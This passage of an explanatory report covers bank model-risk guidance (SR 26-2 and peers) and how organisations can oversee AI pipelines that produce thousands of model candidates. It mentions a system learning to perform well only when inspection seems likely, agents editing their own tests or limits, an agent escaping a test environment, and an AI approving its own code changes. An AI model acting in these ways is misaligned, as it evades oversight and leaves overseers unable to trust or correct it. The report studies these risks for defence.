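In a 2019 opinion, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that SR 11-7 was legally a rule and had to go to Congress for review, although the agencies called it guidance. Not all bankers wanted to abolish it. In October 2025, the Consumer Bankers Association (2025) still called it an effective foundation but argued that clearer guidance would make it easier to adopt AI.

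### Review in proportion to materiality

On April 17, 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) bases the amount of oversight largely on a model's *materiality*, which has two parts:

- *Exposure* is how much the model's output matters to the bank's decisions. The bank can measure it, for example by the size of the loan portfolio that the model affects.
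- *Purpose* is what the bank uses the model for. Models that help it meet regulatory requirements or manage financial risk generally rank higher.

Materiality is separate from *inherent risk*, which comes from complexity, weak data and uncertain assumptions. A simple model can be highly material if the bank bases billions of dollars of lending on it.

A bank may need only to identify a model it considers immaterial, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material. A fraud detector that screens a million payments a day would clearly be material, but a model that forecasts help desk calls probably would not be.

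SR 26-2 keeps the idea of effective challenge but does not require a yearly check of every model. When a model is validated depends on factors such as its purpose and how often and how much it changes. The OCC had already told small banks in 2025 that they did not have to validate models annually.

Validation generally comes before a model's first use, but the new guidance allows for urgent business needs that leave no time for it. The bank should then warn the people who rely on the model about its limitations, and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. The guidance sets no deadline for finishing the validation, so a bank that wants to keep the permission temporary has to set its own, as with any emergency bypass.

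The Federal Reserve also gives more weight to the rigour of a validation than to the validators' place in the organisation. ProSight's *How SR 26-2 changes the model risk playbook* suggests that a bank could defend using outside validators if they have the expertise and authority to challenge the developers. This could help a bank with too few validators of its own, though outside firms need time to learn how the bank uses each model.

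### How much force does the new guidance have?

SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) states that the agencies will not criticise a bank for non-compliance "alone". According to a footnote in the guidance, supervisors can still act if poor management of models leads to a violation of law or to "unsafe or unsound practices".

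The second ground for action depends on how regulators define unsafe practices. In December 2025, Americans for Financial Reform's *Letters to the Regulators* (2025) opposed an OCC and FDIC proposal to limit "unsafe practices" to clear legal violations and measurable losses expected soon. An unvalidated model might not meet either test until it had caused trouble. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat has since asked regulators to scrap policies that make it harder to criticise banks.

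The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The consulting firm KPMG warns smaller banks not to treat this as a complete exemption, because the guidance may also apply to those that rely heavily on complex models.

Charles River Associates (2026) reported that some model risk managers were relieved that they could concentrate on the models that matter most, while others worried about the new expectations for vendor models or the lack of advice on newer kinds of AI. The hosts of Compliance Podcast Network's *Compliance into the Weeds* contrasted 109 pages of earlier OCC guidance with 12 pages of new text, and objected that the new text leaves management to decide what is material.

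### The gap for generative AI

SR 26-2 excludes *generative AI*, which produces content such as text, and *agentic AI*, which can take actions by itself. The agencies call both "novel and rapidly evolving" and tell banks to rely on their general risk management instead. The guidance still covers ordinary machine learning, so it applies to a model that scores payments but not to a generative chatbot that discusses those payments with customers.

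The American Bankers Association welcomed the exclusion. According to ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies issue revised risk management model guidance* (2026), its president said applying the old guidance to AI had created uncertainty and hurt innovation. The American Banker article agrees that the old framework fitted large language models badly, but criticises the agencies for removing it without a replacement. It also warns that errors can pass from one AI agent to the next.

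In April the agencies said they would soon publish a request for information on banks' use of AI. They do not appear to have done so by early December, but by June examiners were raising AI during routine inspections, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that in September an association of state regulators published questions and risk tiers for its members' examiners. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, including many too small to be the main audience for SR 26-2.

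On November 4 the OCC (2026) issued a framework for its own examiners, which calls AI "super intelligence", the administration's new term. The framework assesses risk by what could go wrong, how much authority the system has and how closely people oversee it. For example, a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts. SR 26-2 would not count the simple agent as a model, because it excludes software that follows fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them.

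Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes a framework that distinguishes a person who approves each action in advance from one who watches the system and can step in. Under the framework, banks may choose between the two partly based on the number of actions, and may adapt their validation to systems that change continuously. The framework creates no new expectations for banks, which can learn from it what an examiner might ask but not which answers would be good enough.

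### Britain, Canada and the euro area

Britain and Canada have also adopted review in proportion to risk, but neither excludes generative AI. Britain's rules are in the Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement SS1/23, and Canada's are in Guideline E-23 from its banking and insurance supervisor.

| | US: SR 26-2 | UK: SS1/23 | Canada: E-23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | April 2026 | May 2024 | May 2027 |
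| Main audience | Banks above $30 billion in assets | Banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital | Federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers |
| Generative AI | Excluded | Not excluded | Covered as a form of AI |

SS1/23 makes a named senior manager responsible for a British bank's whole approach to model risk. Banks should also consider applying controls similar to those for models to important rule-based systems that don't count as models, such as a fixed rule that blocks payments.

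In the euro area, a bank also needs its supervisor's permission to use a model that calculates capital. A 2014 EU regulation required permission for large changes to these models too. For credit risk, the test used *risk-weighted assets*, a total in which riskier loans count for more. A change needed permission if it lowered the bank's total by at least 1.5%, or lowered the part the model covered by at least 15%.

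Suppose a bank had €200 billion of risk-weighted assets, and its mortgage model covered €20 billion of them. A change that cut the mortgage figure by €3.2 billion, or 16%, would have needed permission. For a cut of €2 billion, which is 10% of the mortgage figure and 1% of the total, the bank would only have had to notify the supervisor two months in advance. Banks could report the smallest changes afterwards. Some changes of method needed permission whatever their effect on the total.

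Only decreases counted towards these limits, because a decrease lets the bank hold less capital. The regulation also barred banks from splitting one large change into several small ones. It let supervisors block a change, but only for one class of models, which would not have included the fraud detector.

### 60 validators and 3,000 models

Reliable figures on model inventories, validation staff and backlogs are scarce. McKinsey estimated in 2017 that the number of models at large institutions was growing by 10–25% a year, but that doesn't show how many models each validator covers. The bank in this illustration is therefore invented.

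Suppose a bank has 3,000 models and 60 validators, each of whom completes 12 reviews a year. Together they complete 720 reviews a year, so reviewing every model once would take more than four years. To review every model each year, the bank would need 250 validators.

The bank instead divides its models into three tiers. It reviews 300 every year and 900 every three years, and only monitors the other 1,800:

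300 + 900/3 = 600 reviews a year

This leaves the validators time for 120 more reviews, which they could do on new models before their first use. But if the inventory grows fourfold in the same proportions, the bank needs 2,400 reviews.

| Inventory and policy | Reviews needed a year | Validators needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 models, all reviewed yearly | 3,000 | 250 |
| 3,000 models, three tiers | 600 | 50 |
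| 12,000 models, three tiers | 2,400 | 200 |

Tiers cut the review work by 80%, but the work still grows in proportion to the inventory. At McKinsey's growth rates, the spare capacity would last between ten months and two years, even if the bank never used it for new models. Reviewing models less often would help, but not enough. If the bank had 12,000 models and reviewed the 1,200 in the top tier every other year, that tier would need 600 reviews a year. The validators could then do only 120 reviews a year for the 3,600 models in the middle tier, or one review per model every 30 years.

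The number of reviews depends on which models the bank adds. If all 9,000 new models were immaterial, the bank would still need only 600 reviews. In *Model risk guidance, private fund reporting and more* (2026), PwC expects SR 26-2 to make it easier to justify lighter treatment of the less important models in large stress-testing inventories, while those that drive the main capital figures stay under close review.

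Monitoring takes time too. If the bank checks each of the 1,800 models monthly and 1% of the checks raise a false alarm, staff have to investigate 216 false alarms a year. With 7,200 models in that tier, they would have to investigate 864.

### What can go wrong with tiers

A model can be in the wrong tier from the start, or end up there when its use changes. Suppose a bank builds a model to choose which customers receive a marketing letter, and a manager later uses its scores to set credit limits. Nobody has validated the model for lending, and the bank's monitoring doesn't reveal the problem because it only measures how well the model predicts replies to letters.

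If 3% of the 1,800 monitored models belong in a higher tier, 54 models are missing reviews they should have. The bank could use its spare capacity to look for these models. A random sample of 120 would contain about four of them on average and have a 97% chance of containing at least one. The sample could be much larger if validators checked only whether each model is in the right tier, which takes less time than a full validation.

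Models that are individually immaterial can do serious damage together. Suppose 200 of them each affect $50 million of lending, and each underestimates or overestimates losses by $200,000. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel out, and the total error is typically about √200 × $200,000, or $2.8 million. If all 200 models underestimate losses because they use the same faulty property values, the total error is $40 million, though each model's error might be within its monitoring limits.

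SR 26-2 tells banks to consider such *aggregate risk*, including shared data, assumptions and methods. ProSight reports a suggestion that banks assess it separately, in addition to rating individual models. A bank could record in its inventory which data each model uses, then validate the property values separately. One review would then cover a fault that validators might dismiss as minor in each of 200 separate reviews.

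Banks also face pressure to put models in lower tiers. Developers want to release them sooner, and a validation manager with a backlog has a reason to agree. With 12,000 models, the bank could get back to 720 reviews a year by putting 360 in the top tier, 1,080 in the middle and the other 10,560 under monitoring alone. The share under monitoring alone would rise from 60% to 88%, even though none of the models had become less important.

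A bank can also shorten the queue by deciding that some tools aren't models. SR 11-7 covered quantitative methods in general, but SR 26-2 covers only "complex" ones. A bank could therefore argue that a simple scoring formula no longer belongs in its inventory. Some of these tools may not need a validator, but once they leave the inventory, the bank may stop checking whether they have become important.

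SS1/23 offers some protection, because it calls for independent reassessment of the tiers. A bank can also define materiality by amounts that developers can't easily dispute, such as the value of the loans a model affects, and require the validators' agreement before anyone lowers a tier. If the validators have more work than they can finish, the bank should report the overdue reviews to its board. The board can hire more validators or limit new models, but only if reclassifying models hasn't hidden the backlog.

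## How can a pipeline cope with more candidates than it can review?

The bank in the last example had 3,000 models. A pipeline that creates 10,000 candidates a day would produce that many in about seven hours, and people could review only a small fraction of the candidates. The organisation has to decide which candidates people should review, and whether they should review the system that creates the models instead of individual models.

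### Drexler's automated services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler described advanced AI as a large collection of specialised services instead of one machine pursuing its own goals. Some of these services develop new AI by proposing designs, writing code, and training and testing models. These tools help build better ones, so progress can accelerate without any system rewriting itself. People decide what the services are for and approve the products. Drexler argued that this oversight need not slow research much, because nobody has to inspect every algorithm the services try. His argument applies to a promotion gate only if few products need approval.

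OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, AI agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work in the company's research organisation. Experiments per active experimenter reached their highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, though the company's computing power had also grown. People had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. They still set research priorities and decide whether to deploy a model.

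Hambardzumyan and colleagues estimate that a conventional research agent can evaluate only about 1 to 20 candidates a day on tasks that need a lot of computing, because it waits for each training run to finish. Their system, which built models for Kaggle competitions, used eight GPUs (the chips that train models) in parallel and ran about eight times as many experiments. At 18 candidates per GPU a day, eight GPUs would produce 144, and about 560 could produce 10,000. A company could make that many versions of a fraud detector or a chatbot's prompt in a day, though nobody could train that many of the largest language models.

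### When the queue never clears

Suppose the card issuer has eight reviewers who each work eight hours a day, or 3,840 minutes in total.

| Candidates a day | Time for each |
|---|---|
| 144 | 27 minutes |
| 1,000 | 4 minutes |
| 10,000 | 23 seconds |

If a proper review takes half an hour, the team can finish 128 a day. When 144 candidates arrive each day, the queue grows by 16 a day and reaches 1,600 after 100 working days. It will keep growing until the team drops some candidates or shortens the reviews.

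Delays become serious even before arrivals exceed capacity. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, candidates arrive at random and some take longer to review than others. The average time from submission to decision is then

1 / (μ − λ)

A reviewer can finish μ candidates a day, and λ arrive each day. When μ is 16 and λ is 12.8, the average time from arrival to decision is 2.5 working hours. It rises to 10 hours when λ is 15.2 and to 50 hours when λ is 15.84.

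After Assembled, a software company, adopted coding agents, its median wait for a first code review rose from 3.5 hours to over 16, according to co-founder John Wang in *Code review bottlenecks* (2026). Engineers were writing many more changes but merging only slightly more.

A pipeline can run short of live traffic for testing even if it has enough reviewers. Ruling out a one-in-a-million failure takes about 3 million clean requests, so a service with 10 million requests a day could test only three candidates a day, and doing so would send nine-tenths of its requests to unproven models. If the team limited testing to a tenth of the traffic, it could finish one candidate every three days.

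Shadow deployment uses traffic more efficiently, because 100 candidates can score copies of the same request. But every copy takes computing power, and the team doesn't find out how users would have reacted.

### Promoting only a few finalists

Automated tests could rank all 10,000 candidates and pass the top ten to the eight human reviewers, who would then have over six hours of work time for each finalist.

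Ranking candidates by test score can put faulty ones at the top, because some faults raise the score. Suppose 9,900 fraud detectors are sound and equally accurate, so their scores differ only by luck, with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. Another 100 rely on a field that staff fill in after a customer disputes a payment. The stored test cases include this field, which adds 0.6 points to those candidates' scores, but it will be empty when a live payment arrives. On average, about seven of the top ten candidates will have this fault, although only 1% of all candidates do.

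A larger holdout set would make this worse, because it would reduce the score differences due to luck but not the faulty models' advantage, so those models could take all ten places. Reviewers therefore need to find out why each finalist scored well. They should also see finalists from several unrelated designs, because the top ten may be near-copies of one model.

A noisy ranking can also discard the best candidate. Hambardzumyan and colleagues cite earlier experiments with research agents that chose their final competition entry by validation score. Choosing by test score would have increased the share of runs that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points, because the agents had often built a better model than the one they submitted. A working pipeline can't choose this way because the test answers aren't available in advance, but a separate selection set can recover some of the loss.

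### Sorting candidates by risk

Risk tiers, which banks already use for their models, would help if most candidates could do little harm. If 1% of the 10,000 daily candidates were high-risk, the reviewers would have 38 minutes for each one. If the number of candidates then rose tenfold, they would have less than four minutes for each.

Software would have to sort the candidates, because a ten-second look at each one would take up almost half of the reviewers' day. If the software mislabelled one high-risk candidate in 20, five a day would go unreviewed, or about 1,800 a year. The issuer should therefore base the tiers on facts that the system producing the candidates can't alter, such as which payments a model may hold.

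The company Assembled built an automated reviewer that approves low-risk changes. Wang calls the early results "very promising". Assembled would also need people to check some of the changes the reviewer approved, because faster approvals alone wouldn't show that it sorts changes correctly.

### Inspecting a random sample

The issuer's reviewers could draw 128 of the day's candidates at random and give each a full review. The sample would be much more useful for finding problems in the system that produces the candidates than for stopping bad ones directly. Any one bad candidate would have only a 1.3% chance of inspection, so the sample would stop very few. If 2% of candidates were defective and reviewers found 70% of the defects in their sample, they would find at least one defect on about 84% of days. If they traced a defect to a mislabelled data source, they could fix every other candidate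 that used the same data.

Many defects can remain even when reviewers find none in a sample. By the rule of three, finding none in 128 candidates only rules out, with 95% confidence, a defect rate above about 2.3%, or 230 of 10,000 candidates a day. If reviewers miss 30% of defects, the limit rises to about 335 a day.

Sampling is especially weak against rare, severe faults. If one candidate a day had a fault that could freeze every card in the country, reviewers would need 54 days to have an even chance of inspecting at least one of them.

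Random checks can make people more careful because they dislike getting caught, but an automated system changes only if someone uses the results to adjust or retrain it. The issuer should draw the sample after candidates arrive and keep any sign of an inspection out of their inputs. Otherwise, a system trained on inspection results could learn to produce good work only when an inspection is likely.

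### Approving the process

Reviewers can approve the system that makes the candidates, much as the FDA approves a plan for future changes to a medical device. The approval might cover the training code, the data sources, the tests and the largest change allowed in each measurement. Candidates within those limits could go ahead without individual sign-off, so human review would no longer grow with the number of candidates.

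A mistake in approving a process could do much more damage than a mistake in approving one model. Suppose individual review lets through defective candidates 2% of the time, while a process approval has a 2% chance of missing a fault that affects every candidate. The average defect rate is the same, but under process approval the defects all come from the few faulty processes. The issuer might have no trouble with 49 approved processes and then get 10,000 bad candidates a day from the fiftieth.

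An automated search will also tend to choose models close to the limits. Suppose the issuer lets a model delay up to two in every 1,000 honest customers. Holding more payments usually catches more fraud, so a search that maximises fraud caught will probably settle close to two, whereas a human team might have stopped at one. The issuer should therefore set each limit at a level it would accept in every release.

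The process can change after its approval too. A research agent may edit its own training code many times a day, so the approval has to specify what the agent is allowed to edit, which should exclude the tests, the limits and the holdout labels. The issuer could also make the approval expire after three months or 50 promotions, and have reviewers inspect a random sample of candidates until then.

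### Limiting the number of releases

If the issuer capped releases at two a week, its eight reviewers could together spend 160 hours on each one. Teams could get around this cap by putting more changes in each release. If each change had a 2% chance of being defective, a release with 100 changes would have an 87% chance of containing at least one defect, so the cap has to apply to changes as well as releases.

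A limit on one kind of work may also shift effort to another. After the August 2026 warning about Astra's cyberattack abilities, OpenAI restricted work on that model to more secure environments. Over the following week, the number of GPUs assigned to training experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. OpenAI considers this consistent with researchers switching to unrestricted models. The restriction could still make the Astra work safer, but it barely reduced the total number of GPUs used for these experiments.

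### Making every model wait

A waiting period alone does not help an overloaded gate. According to Little's law, the average number of items in a queue equals their arrival rate multiplied by the average time they spend there. If 10,000 candidates a day each had to wait 14 days, 140,000 would be waiting at any time, and 10,000 would still come out of the waiting period each day. The wait helps if new evidence, such as customer disputes, arrives in the meantime, but it can slow development if each model is needed to build the next.

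Anthropic is trying to slow such a loop. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes laws that would include speed limits on AI development, to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors without people. Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model in their own AI research. Amodei calls this "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop" (quoted in Gould and Bostock, 2026, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*).

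Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait as an experiment. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable.

Gould and Bostock put the 14-day and 60-day waits into a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. The 14-day wait delayed the predicted arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 37 days, and the 60-day wait delayed it by 126 days. The effect was small because researchers could keep working with the previous AI model, which was only slightly worse.

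Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day promise hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that there might be six more generations of Claude once self-improvement takes off, in which case the waits would total 84 days. This estimate depends on very uncertain assumptions about how AI will develop, but it is far short of a year. The waits could still be worthwhile if Anthropic used them to find faults in each model before that model helped to build its successor.

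### Giving the reviews to AI

AI reviewers could examine 10,000 candidates a day if the issuer bought enough computing power. Software companies already use them to review code. In November 2026, Anthropic launched a beta of Claude Ship, a set of agents that review proposed changes on GitHub. *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* (Smith, 2026) describes it as a response to developers producing code far faster than their teams can review it.

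GitHub lets its AI assistant, Copilot, approve changes, and that approval can count towards the number a project requires (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, September 1, 2026). The feature is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain files. If someone adds to a change after Copilot has approved it, GitHub cancels the approval, as it does with a human reviewer's.

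A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had announced that Copilot could automatically review changes from bots, including Copilot's own coding agent. Neither announcement mentions a rule against combining the two features. If a project required only one approval and its administrators enabled both features, Copilot might be able to write a change and approve it with no human review.

At OpenAI, an AI reviewer checks every engineer's code for security problems and can block it without human involvement, according to Four Signals' *OpenAI gave an AI the power to block its own engineers’ code* (2026), which summarises a report by The New Stack. Blocking is usually safer to automate than approving. An engineer whose good change is blocked is likely to complain, so people can find and correct the mistake. If an AI reviewer approves a bad change, people may not notice until it causes harm.

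A change that passes an AI reviewer may still have faults. In a December 2025 post on its alignment blog, OpenAI explained that it preferred settings that produced few false alarms, even though the reviewer would then miss more real problems, because developers might start to ignore a reviewer that raised too many false alarms. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) reports that over 80% of developers' reactions to OpenAI's reviewer were positive. But developers can react only to the comments they receive, so this figure doesn't measure how many faults the reviewer missed.

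### Reviewers with the same blind spots

Trębacz notes that OpenAI's code reviewer and code generator are part of the same model. They may therefore make similar mistakes, which would make the review less useful.

Suppose each AI reviewer finds 70% of defects. If their misses are independent, a few reviewers together will find nearly all of them. Now suppose every reviewer misses the same 20% of defects and finds 87.5% of the rest. Each still finds 70% overall, but adding reviewers helps much less.

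| Number of reviewers | Defects missed if errors are independent | Defects missed with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 21% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 20% |
| 10 | Under 0.001% | 20% |

The results are even worse if the model that produces the candidates has the same blind spot. Suppose it checks its own work and fixes 87.5% of the defects it can detect. Two-thirds of the remaining defects will then be in the blind spot, so a reviewer that shares that blind spot would find only 29% of the defects it receives, down from 70% in a test on unfiltered work.

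A reviewer model from another developer might have different weaknesses, though models trained on similar data often make the same mistakes. Better evidence can also help. Trębacz reports that a reviewer with access to the whole codebase did significantly better than one that saw only the changed lines. The issuer could also compare a candidate's scores with later customer disputes, which don't depend on any AI reviewer's judgement. It could estimate how much its reviewers' weaknesses overlap by giving them all the same planted defects and counting the defects that none of them caught.

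### Judgements without an answer key

AI reviewers may be much less useful when there is no clear right answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Experienced researchers scored the proposals from one to five, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test used 92 pairs whose scores differed by at least two points and came from strongly confident researchers.

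The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. The small number of pairs gives the model's score a margin of error of about ten points, so it may have done little better than guessing. Two other leading models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, scored near chance.

If the issuer used such a judge to run a knockout contest among eight finalists, the best finalist would have to win three comparisons. With a judge that is 60% accurate, the best finalist would win about 22% of the time, compared with 12.5% if the issuer chose at random. With a judge that is 77% accurate, it would win about 46% of the time.

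Baig and colleagues also found some evidence of a bias that several AI reviewers could share. When both proposals addressed the same question, models seemed to put too much weight on how well each one answered it. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different questions.

Human judgement was unreliable too. The researchers' estimated agreement was only 53% before the discussions and the selection of confident answers. Replacing an AI judge with a hurried person might therefore improve little. Research proposals also differ from finished models, so this is only indirect evidence about how well AI would judge whether a fraud detector is fit for use.

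### Do rejected candidates matter?

Counting every candidate may seem pointless if only a few serve users, since a fraud detector that stays in a test environment can't freeze anyone's card. If a card issuer thoroughly reviews ten finalists a day, it may not need to examine the other 9,990 candidates.

This is mostly right for a fraud detector, which only turns payment records into scores. But the rejected candidates still affect the choice of finalists. Each one is another chance for a lucky or faulty model to reach the top of the ranking, and if its score guides the search, it also makes the test set less reliable.

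Models that can take actions may do harm before anyone promotes them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not revealed, so the company paused access and used the failures to design new tests. The attack on Hugging Face also involved an unreleased model. Scientific American reports that OpenAI had loosened safeguards to measure the model's full hacking abilities, and that an agent found an unexpected way out of the test environment.

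A gate just before public release comes too late for models that could cause harm before then. The team needs an earlier gate, before a candidate first gets access to tools, a network or staff. Every candidate that gets this access has to pass the earlier gate, so the team can reduce its review work by testing most candidates without that access.
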